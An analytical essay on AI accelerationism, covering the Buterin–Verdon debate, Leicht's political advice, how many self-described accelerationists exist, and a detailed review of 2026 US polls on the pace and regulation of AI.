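Vitalik Buterin and Beff Jezos debated for more than an hour and a half in March 2026 on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. According to the notes to the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. Both men fear that a few companies or governments will control advanced AI, and both see open-source models as part of the remedy.

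Buterin thinks people can choose the direction of technology, and history supports him. Solar power is cheap today partly because governments paid for panels when they were expensive, and treaties have kept most countries from building nuclear weapons. Verdon has argued both for and against the idea that people can choose, and his better argument is that planners know too little to choose well. For example, few people in the early 1990s would have listed graphics chips for video games among the technologies most important to AI.

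They also disagree about who should choose. Verdon leaves it to competition. Buterin trusts neither profit nor a committee, and Unchained quotes his complaint about plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He would rather have many people direct money towards defensive projects that no company can profit from. One method he has helped to develop, quadratic funding, tops up small donations from a common pool. In its basic form, a project receives

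(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the amounts its donors gave. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. The formula rewards breadth of support over wealth. It also rewards anyone who can pose as a hundred people, and Buterin admits that it tends to become a popularity contest, in which little-known but essential software gets nothing. His newer scheme asks jurors to compare pairs of projects and uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to the rest. These methods might fund air filters well, but they would do little to redirect the far larger sums that companies spend on frontier AI.

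Verdon and Buterin disagree most deeply about what happens if attackers have the advantage. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of the debate from BitcoinEthereumNews, Verdon argues that broad competition spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it, and that pausing to build safeguards lets less scrupulous developers get ahead. Buterin replies in *d/acc: one year later* that spreading power does not help if anyone who has it can do irreparable damage. Suppose each group with a dangerous technology has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 0.01 per cent with a hundred such groups and 63 per cent with a million.

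Verdon could answer that a single group in control might be the catastrophe. Buterin agrees, which is why he wants better defences before dangerous abilities spread. He also predicts that people frightened by constant attacks will accept a protector who never gives up power, so Verdon's approach could end in the dictatorship Verdon most wants to avoid. Buterin's plan works only if defenders can win. If no filter or vaccine could keep up with engineered viruses, he would have only his temporary slowdown left.

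Some investors have acted on his ideas. During its interview with him, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, advertised a twelve-week programme for founders of defensive technology companies. The programme paid founders a stipend in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model, but defensive technologies such as air filters and secure software are also much cheaper to build.

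### What accelerationists might concede

Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, gives accelerationists a more practical reason to moderate. In *Failing the Future* (Leicht, April 2026), he argued that they were losing. Their main demand was that Congress block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. Although Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, accelerationists had won neither this nor much else in domestic policy. Their super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, had given its targets free publicity.

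Leicht thinks those who stall damage their own cause in several ways. When a serious accident or an alarming poll finally makes politicians act, the available proposals will be other people's. Until then, the least careful companies can release harmful products and turn the public further against AI. In the 2028 presidential primaries, moderate candidates will have no answer to rivals who promise a pause. He doesn't think AI safety advocates should celebrate, because he expects hurried and badly designed laws to follow.

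He advises accelerationists to concede a good deal soon after the 2026 midterm elections. He says they should accept a federal law broad enough for moderates to defend in a debate, with at least some help for workers and some third-party oversight of AI companies. They should also let their allies support it openly, and spend money on helping moderates instead of attacking them. He doubts that the existing super PAC will change, so he hopes new donors will fund a more moderate organisation. He sees a hopeful sign in an OpenAI policy paper that proposes large social reforms, though he says it might be mostly for show.

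The midterms partly bore Leicht out, though he had expected stalling to work until about 2028. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow data centre construction, and those states have more than 40 per cent of planned US capacity, according to *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers* (Parekh, 2026). *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) calls the backlash against data centres a crucial element in the Democrats' victories. But voters who object to a data centre near their homes may have no view on testing frontier models, and a law on third-party oversight would not win them back.

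An accelerationist who expects superintelligence by 2028 could also reject the advice, because two more years without regulation might be all they want, and what politicians do afterwards would hardly matter. Leicht's argument is much stronger for people who expect to build and sell AI for decades, as most investors presumably do.

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, part of "progress studies", a movement that studies why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. In his essay "Towards a Philosophy of Safety" (2022), he argued that safety is part of progress and that people have to work for it, since new technology removes old dangers and creates new ones. His history of factory safety gives an example. Early in the twentieth century, American states began to make employers pay for work injuries regardless of fault. This gave employers a reason to put guards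 on machines, and factories became both safer and more productive.

This supports Buterin's preference for liability and counts against the idea that every safety rule slows progress. But factory owners learned from thousands of separate accidents, and nobody could rely on learning that way from a system that escaped human control.

The table sets these positions beside the earlier ones. Several people in it want fast development and also take existential risk seriously.

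| Position | Speed of frontier AI | Role of the state | Openness of models | Weight given to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism (Verdon) | As fast as possible | No AI rules for now | Open, to spread power | Low for AI; fears stagnation and tyranny more |
| Free markets (Andreessen) | As fast as possible | Punish misuse, fund basic research | Open, without barriers | Almost none |
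| Permissionless innovation (Thierer) | Fast by default | Must show that serious harm is likely | Allowed by default | Makes an exception for catastrophic harm |
| National competition (Trump administration) | Faster than China | Fewer rules, but more direct intervention | Developers choose, within export controls | Low; more concerned with hacking and rivals |
| Swift development, then a pause (Bostrom) | Fast, then a short wait before full deployment | Limited; prefers the leading developer to pause | Not central | High, weighed against deaths from delay |
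| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Slower than defensive technology, with an emergency brake | Liability and shared control of the brake | Mostly open | High |
| Moderate accelerationism (as Leicht proposes) | Fast, with public consent | Third-party oversight and help for workers | Not central | Risks need a serious answer |
| Safety as part of progress (Crawford) | Fast, with safety work alongside | Laws that reward safety | Not central | Serious enough to need deliberate work |

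## What it means to say that accelerationists are a small minority

Seven of the eight positions just compared favour fast development of frontier AI, but only Verdon and Andreessen want it to go as fast as possible, and only Verdon helped found e/acc. The number of accelerationists therefore depends on which of these positions count as accelerationist.

### Who says they are few

The most direct claim that accelerationists are a small minority came from Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, in June 2026. She had recently seen a documentary that gave a lot of time to AI optimists, perhaps Verdon most of all. In *What is up with e/acc*, she asked, "Are there even many e/accs?" and suspected that the movement "barely exists". She could think of few notable members, and the three or so she had spoken to each held unusual views of their own. She thought e/acc looks bigger than it is because it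 infuriates its opponents, attracts trolls and gives journalists someone colourful to quote against AI safety. She guessed that the real opposition is more like an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk but never got round to thinking about it.

These are Grace's own impressions, and someone who worries about AI may not meet many accelerationists. She asked readers to correct her. In the LessWrong discussion of *What is up with e/acc*, one commenter called the movement "a pretty small subculture" and said that, as far as they knew, none of the leading figures at the main laboratories belonged to it. Another said that London's large e/acc meetups had stopped, although smaller ones continued under different names. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist*, another 2026 LessWrong post, called the movement "for the most part, dead" because people had stopped mentioning it on Twitter and on popular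 technology podcasts.

Noys also wrote in 2025 that there might seem to be "very few accelerationists standing", but he defined accelerationists as people who hope technology will carry society beyond capitalism, which excludes Verdon and Andreessen. None of these writers had counted how many accelerationists there are.

### Few but powerful, or many without the label

Some critics accept that accelerationists are few but think their number hardly matters. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, says of people with extravagant hopes for AI that "the kooks are now in power". She is criticizing a much wider group than e/acc, one that includes effective altruists, whom Verdon and his friends set out to mock. Her essay is better evidence that technology billionaires are powerful than that accelerationists are.

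The writer Jasmine Sun makes a stronger version of the argument in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. She argues that so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs could affect all of civilisation. On this view, fifty accelerationists in the right jobs would matter more than a million on social media. Grace's claim about numbers could still be true, but it would be much less reassuring.

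The other rival account does contradict her. A LessWrong reply said there are far more believers than she thinks, because many people in technology would turn out to hold e/acc views "if you grilled them". They don't spend hours on forums explaining why AI is good, but anyone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will want AI's cures and growth sooner. Another commenter put Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Sacks and JD Vance in this group, along with "probably most people in silicon valley". *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* suggests that such people dropped the label because accelerationism "simply became normal", so announcing it no longer set anyone apart.

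This is plausible for Silicon Valley but less so for the public. Heavy use of AI is weak evidence that people want it to develop faster, because they can use it every day and still want it to slow down. Newcomer's *US public opinion is shifting hard*, a review of 13 polls, found that Americans were using AI more at work but that both blue-collar and white-collar workers were wary of it.

General support for innovation doesn't identify accelerationists either. Grace noticed that the optimists in the documentary mostly said things that AI safety researchers also believe, for example that AI could cure diseases and that technology has generally been good for people.

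### Five groups to count

The two sides are often counting different people. From the narrowest group to the widest, they could mean:

1. people who call themselves e/acc
2. people who accept its doctrine about thermodynamics, markets and the future of intelligence
3. people who want AI development to go faster
4. people who oppose new regulation of AI
5. people who expect AI to do good.

The groups tend to get larger down the list, but they don't fit neatly inside one another. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nick Land wants acceleration but does not expect it to be good for humans. One person who replied to Grace is "pro-AI", opposes banning technology under any circumstances, would more or less accept safety rules, and thinks major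 catastrophes are possible. A pollster could count that person as an accelerationist or not, depending on the question.

**People who call themselves e/acc.** No published survey appears to have asked about e/acc by name, and an ordinary poll would struggle to measure such a small group. If a poll of n randomly chosen people finds no members of a group, the group could still make up to about 3/n of the population, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 2,000 respondents, that is 0.15 per cent, or about 400,000 American adults.

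Careless answers would have the opposite effect and inflate the count. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "e/acc" without reading it, a poll would produce an estimate of 2.7 million American accelerationists even if there were none. Epoch AI (2026) checked for such answers by including a fictitious service when it asked Americans which AI services they use.

Cheap online polls can also include too many heavy users of X, where e/acc grew up. As the blog post *My hobby* explains, pollsters recruit people who answer questions for gift cards, then use census figures to give more weight to underrepresented groups. The census doesn't record how much time people spend on X, so this weighting can't correct for having too many heavy users.

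**People who accept the doctrine.** Nobody seems to have polled the public on whether the universe favours bigger civilisations. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes the nearest substitute, a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that asked roughly 2,000 American adults about the futures AI companies present as success. Large majorities rejected a world without work, a future run by AI and legal rights for AI. These results suggest little public support for machines succeeding humanity. They are a poor test of support for Andreessen's beliefs, though, because he expects people to keep working and AI to remain a tool.

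The best-measured group is people who want AI to go faster. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which 1 to 8 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too slowly or should speed up.

**People who oppose new regulation.** The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 18 per cent of voters supported a moratorium on AI regulation that Congress was considering. The moratorium would have restricted state regulation, so some supporters may have wanted one federal law instead of fifty state ones, and some opponents may have cared more about states' rights than about AI.

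In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 26 per cent of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society, but only 6 per cent expected very positive ones.

On these figures, every group that pollsters have measured in the United States is a minority, but only the people who want faster AI development are a small one. The same may not be true in other countries. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

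### How the question changes the answer

Dreksler and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters phrase their questions, whom they ask and when. The polls Hendrix collected show how much phrasing matters.

Fox News asked whether "the use of" AI was moving too slowly. A nurse who wishes her hospital would adopt better software could say yes without wanting OpenAI to train its next model sooner. CBS News and YouGov asked what AI companies should do about the speed of their research and development, which is much closer to what accelerationists and their opponents argue about.

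The middle answer is even harder to interpret. People who choose "about right" may be content with the pace or may not care, and a few may be accelerationists who think the companies are already going as fast as they can. In the CBS poll, 37 per cent wanted to keep the current pace and 7 per cent wanted to speed up. A writer could use this poll to put accelerationists at 7 per cent of the country, or at 44 per cent by counting everyone who did not want a slowdown.

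A week later, Quinnipiac University asked a similar question but added a reason to two of the answers. Respondents could say that companies should stop, or slow down, "until their safety can be evaluated", while the other two answers, keeping the current pace and moving faster, included no reason.

| Answer | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
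| Stop or slow down | 55% | 77% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

The wording may not explain the whole difference, since the pollsters also drew different samples. But support for the current pace fell by 23 points, while support for a faster pace fell by only 2. One-sided wording probably sways people without a firm view and has little effect on the few who want to go faster.

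Agree-or-disagree questions have a different fault, which is that some respondents agree with almost any statement. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 69 per cent of its respondents agreed that AI will undermine people's curiosity and critical thinking, and 60 per cent agreed that it will enable scientific breakthroughs. At least 29 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but both figures are probably too high, and a pollster who had asked only about breakthroughs could have reported that most Americans are techno-optimists. Making people choose between two opposing statements avoids this problem.

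A sponsor with a policy goal can influence a poll's results by choosing which statements to test, even when it does the fieldwork honestly. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, wants states to be free to regulate AI. Its brief *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) accuses Republican leaders of trying to "jam preemption" into bills that Congress had to pass. The institute showed voters statements by Andreessen, Sacks, Sam Altman, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV without saying who had made them. Voters agreed most with the pope and least with Andreessen.

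Hiding the names was sensible, since many people would otherwise have judged the speaker instead of the statement. But the pope's statement called on the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", which few people would reject, whatever their view of AI. Voters might have ranked the two statements differently if the institute had picked a quotation from Andreessen about curing diseases.

Many respondents also form an opinion only when asked. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) quotes a survey from that spring in which AI ranked 29th among issues that matter to Americans. When Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* let people answer freely, most knew too little to tell one AI company from another. Such people still answer a question about the right pace of development, but a different question or a frightening news story could easily change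 their answers.

People who give the same answer to a poll about AI may have different technologies in mind. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" and found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The Pew Research Center asked about AI more generally and found far more concern than excitement. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes how researchers tried to explain this gap by repeating one of the polls with 500 adults and then interviewing them about their answers. The respondents had been judging different things, all called "AI". Someone who pictures a navigation app and someone who pictures a superintelligence can both say that AI is moving at about the right pace, and a pollster will count their answers as the same.

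### What forum members and followers can show

No survey has counted the people who call themselves e/acc, so writers often rely on evidence of their online activity. The clearest comparison is on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. Its largest AI forum, r/singularity, had about 4 million members in late November 2026, according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*. Anyone interested in the subject can join, including sceptics. The founders of r/accelerate wanted a more favourable alternative, the Latin Times reported.

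Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a listing from January 2026, includes a "Techno-Accelerationist" forum whose description says "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" should stay away. The listing doesn't name the forum, but the description fits r/accelerate. It had 30,911 members, while r/singularity had 3.8 million, more than 120 times as many. A stricter forum, which bars "decels or neutrals", had 125 members.

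Even if all 30,911 Reddit users were American adults, they would make up about one in 9,000 adults in the country. Reddit has users all over the world, so the true American share is lower. But most people who want faster AI have presumably never looked for a forum about it, so the figure isn't an upper limit on how many hold that view.

The 4 million members of r/singularity are no better as a count of enthusiasts. About 3.4 million of them joined in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made AI famous, and only 223,000 joined in the first eleven months of 2026. New members joined at about twice the usual rate in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, so many of them may have been curious or alarmed. People who lose interest seldom leave, so the total still includes them, along with any automated accounts. According to Create and Grow, a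 marketing blog, Reddit has displayed weekly visitors and contributions instead of members since September 2025. Those figures at least exclude people who have stopped reading.

Follower counts on X have the same faults, and people also follow accounts they dislike. Many of Verdon's critics and the journalists who write about him have good reason to read his posts. Profile labels are slightly better evidence, because people choose to display them. But *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* describes startup founders, far-right posters and well-known investors adding "e/acc" to their profiles around 2024, and they can't all have meant the same thing by it. The London meetups that carried on under other names suggest that people can also drop the label without changing their minds.

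Even a forum that screens its members for agreement can include people who don't share its views. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators of r/accelerate had banned more than 100 people, including some who believed they had created a god or become one.

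## Whether Americans want AI to go faster or slower

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. The poll is a much better guide to public opinion than the membership of a forum, because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and can therefore estimate the error in the results.

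Among Democrats, 76 per cent said AI was developing too quickly. So did 54 per cent of Republicans, although President Trump opposes slowing it down. Among all adults, 31 per cent approved of how he was handling AI.

### How many people 8 per cent is

Pollsters usually state the margin of error for an answer that half the sample gives. For a rarer answer the margin is smaller:

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) / n)

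- p is the share of respondents who gave the answer.
- n is the number of respondents.
- D is the design effect, which measures how much precision a poll loses by differing from a simple random sample. Some kinds of people seldom respond, so pollsters give extra weight to those who do, and a few heavily weighted people can then shift the result.
- 1.96 sets the margin so that about 95 polls in 100 would come within it of the true share.

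A simple random sample of 2,140 people, which has a design effect (D) of 1, would have a margin of error of 2.1 points for an even split. AP and NORC report a margin of 2.9 points, so their poll's D must be about (2.9 / 2.1)², or 1.9. That makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for a similar panel, so a value of 1.9 is not unusual.

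With D at 1.9 and p at 8 per cent, the margin is 1.6 points, so the true share is probably between 6.4 and 9.6 per cent. The United States has about 270 million adults, so that share is 17 to 26 million people, with a best estimate of about 22 million. The low end is more than 500 times the membership of r/accelerate.

The formula accounts for sampling error but not for careless answers. If 3 per cent of respondents picked one of the three answers at random, they would add one percentage point to "too slowly".

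### Why other polls find only 2 per cent

Most other pollsters have found fewer people who think AI is moving too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 per cent gave that answer in February 2026, when the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from its own probability panel. YouGov, which selects respondents from an opt-in panel to resemble the population, also found 2 per cent in early May. It found 1 per cent among 1,604 adult citizens in a poll that began on 29 May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Fox News found 6 per cent among registered voters in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

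| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Probability panel | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Opt-in panel | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Opt-in panel | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Probability panel | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

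Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 2 and 8 per cent, because Pew's sample was large enough that the margin of error on its 2 per cent is about half a point.

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it. Leaving those people out raises Pew's "too fast" share to 75 per cent. Doing the same with YouGov's second poll gives 74 per cent, close to the 71 per cent in its first. A "not sure" option therefore makes the majority look smaller, but it has little effect on the "too slowly" share. For that share to rise from 2 per cent to 8 in Pew's poll, more than a third of the undecided would have had to choose "too slowly", which only one in 42 of the people with an opinion did.

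The wording may explain more of the difference between polls. The AP-NORC and Fox News polls, which have the highest shares for "too slow", asked about AI in the United States. Pew and YouGov seem to have asked about AI in general. Naming the country may remind some people of China, and a person can believe that AI as a whole is advancing quickly but that America should be moving faster.

The timing of a poll may also affect its results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by late September, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one. People who had never thought about the question may then have taken a side. That month, 7 per cent of people in a CBS News poll and 5 per cent in a Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to speed up. But Fox News had already found 6 per cent in January, before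 these statements.

Nobody seems to have tested these explanations by asking the same people both questions. For now, the fairest reading is that 2 and 8 per cent are both accurate answers to different questions asked at different times. By either figure, people who think AI is moving too slowly are heavily outnumbered, and some of them may want it only a little faster.

### Too fast, slow down or stop

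The 71 per cent who told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast did not say that anyone should slow it down. Some may mean mainly that AI has surprised them. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of adults said in March that it was developing faster than they had expected.

Others may think nobody can do anything about AI's pace. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He worries about losing his job to them, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, also expects AI to keep progressing fast, and the speed doesn't bother her.

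When CBS News asked in September what AI companies should do, 55 per cent wanted them to stop or slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed this up as a wish to slow development "but not stop it". A week later, the share who told AP and NORC that AI was developing too quickly was nine points higher. Some people may dislike the pace but not want to tell companies to change it, though the two samples may also have differed.

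In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent supported a slowdown tied to safety checks. This suggests that many people who would otherwise leave the pace alone accept a temporary delay for a specific purpose. Such a delay is closer to pacing (limiting the speed of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up) than to a permanent halt.

Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September said AI was moving too fast. This is the smallest share in any of the polls, even though the sponsor had good reason to want a large one. The survey was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress.

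### Rules against speed

Wanting slower AI development is different from wanting stricter rules. A testing law might delay a model by a few weeks, while a chip shortage could delay it by a year. Accelerationists oppose most rules because they expect them to slow development, so polls are most useful when people have to choose between rules and speed.

A Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, published in September 2025, found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question fairly includes a drawback for each option, but it doesn't specify how much slower development would be. It also combines AI safety with data security, so someone who cares only about the privacy of her medical records would have chosen the same answer as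 someone who fears extinction.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which argues for government oversight of advanced AI, varied its wording more. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results of five questions that made people choose between more and less oversight:

| Choice offered | More oversight | Less oversight |
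|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| A formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

The first question is the most favourable to regulation. The option supporting standards mentioned preventing AI from escaping human control or being used to make bioweapons. The option against regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity, which is close to Andreessen's position but hard to choose right after reading about bioweapons. More voters, between a fifth and a quarter, chose the alternative when it was a milder form of oversight, such as voluntary review.

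That is probably a better estimate of how many Americans lean towards light regulation, and it is several times the share who say AI is moving too slowly. Many of these people presumably like the current pace and don't want the government to interfere.

Support for a ban in the institute's polling depended heavily on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, support for the ban fell to 21 per cent. Campaigners for a ban and accelerationists could each quote the result that suits them, but together the results mean that most voters would accept more powerful AI if developers had to meet safety standards, and would prefer a ban to no regulation.

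Opinion on local data centres followed the same pattern. Fifty-seven per cent of voters preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred an identically worded ban to data centres whose AI systems had to meet standards.

Pre-emption of state laws, the accelerationists' main demand in Congress, had the least support of all. Only 16 per cent of voters wanted to stop states from making any AI rules, while 50 per cent would allow state rules until there is a federal law and 20 per cent would allow them permanently. The Institute for Family Studies had found similar support, 18 per cent, for the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025. Even among Republicans, only 20 per cent favoured barring the states, according to the AI Policy Institute.

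Most Americans seem to want the government to do more to regulate AI, even though most doubt it can do so effectively. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, five points more than a year earlier. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Techno-libertarians might take some comfort from that distrust, but about six in ten also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

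### Whether the sponsors matter

Several of the organisations that publish these polls want more regulation, including the AI Policy Institute, Bores's group, the Future of Life Institute, Tech Oversight and the Institute for Family Studies. AP-NORC, Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and the news organisations don't campaign for it, and their polls also find majorities on the same side.

Gallup's partner for the 2025 survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had a reason to hope for the opposite result. The group, founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, aims to help America compete with China in technology.

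The AI Policy Institute's results are not always less favorable to AI than those of neutral pollsters either. It found that 56 per cent of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. In the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent more concerned and 9 per cent more excited, perhaps because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

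The institute's most impressive figures deserve more suspicion. It reported that 86 per cent of voters agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 82 per cent agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. These agree-or-disagree questions mentioned no trade-off, and few people would oppose an off switch. AP and NORC got a similar result, about eight in ten, when they asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. That question mentioned no trade-off either, so the two polls' agreement doesn't show what people would give up for control.

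### How opinion has changed since 2021

Pew has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The wording was slightly different in the first year.

| Pew survey | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
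| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months after December 2022, when millions of people first used a chatbot and prominent researchers signed the open letter asking for a pause. Concern rose by 14 points and then stayed level for three years. During that time AI became much more capable, and Pew found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. These figures give little support to accelerationists who expect people to lose their fear once they try the technology, or to campaigners who describe a public turning steadily against AI.

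The best early figures on the pace of AI development come from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of AI and other minds. The survey found that 49 per cent of Americans thought development was too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 19 per cent were not sure. Only 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Pew offered respondents much the same four answers in February 2026. The share choosing "too fast" was 14 points higher than in the AIMS survey and the share choosing the middle answer was 11 points lower, while the share choosing "too slow" was almost unchanged.

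The two organisations drew their samples differently, so some of that rise may not be real. But the rise suggests that most of the people who changed their minds had been content with the pace. Accelerationists had few supporters to begin with, so they did not lose many.

In the same AIMS survey, 71 per cent supported regulation that slows AI down, 22 points more than the share who thought AI was moving too fast (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). Part of the difference arises because the AIMS researchers include people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion, which raises the percentage.

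Question wording can also increase the small share of Americans who say they want faster AI development. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, 72 per cent still wanted to slow it, but 15 per cent wanted to speed it up. The increase appears to have come from people who had been undecided or neutral. This is one of the few signs that accelerationists could win more public support by explaining their case, though they would still be outnumbered almost five to one.

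### The best figures for the other side

Accelerationists can point to a survey that has run every day since 18 April 2024. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, pays 11 Americans a day to say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." He had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) scores them from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). The average over the last 30 days was 0.46, so support still slightly outweighed opposition.

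That fits with older surveys. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 41 per cent of Americans supported the development of AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Jones asked a similar question every week for 82 weeks, ending in April 2022, and the average never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

But his statement doesn't mention speed, and a person can support further development while wanting AI companies to slow down. Jones writes that fast progress has "*not yet* engendered a desire to pause", but he did not ask about a pause. He also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement, so the result probably overstates support.

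Jones's respondents come from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Prolific users with 1,099 people from panels built to match the population more closely. Of the Prolific users, 64 per cent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the other sample. Prolific users also saw less risk from AI and were less likely to support a ban on developing sentient AI (57 per cent compared with 66). Jones's average is therefore probably too high, and he could not easily correct it by weighting, because differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI did not reliably account for the gap.

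The trend in Jones's series is more trustworthy, because he has always recruited in the same place. Support rose until about April 2025, then fell by almost one point a year on the seven-point scale. Jones predicted that the average would reach roughly zero in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

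Pew's figures barely changed over the same period. The surveys may have measured different things, since someone who was already more concerned than excited about AI can become more opposed to it without changing their answer to Pew.

Accelerationists can also find some support in favourability polls. *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* (Renbarger, 2026) cites a February 2026 survey of 1,228 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. Favourable views of AI led by 16 points among men and 29 points among Black voters, while unfavourable views led by 10 points among women. Many of those who view AI favourably like the AI products they use, but the survey is no evidence that they want OpenAI or Google to build new models sooner.

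### How firm these opinions are

Voters in Bores's poll ranked AI last among 13 issues. A person can want slower AI and still vote based on other issues, such as prices or health care. In June, three quarters of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but people are often wrong about what they will care about later.

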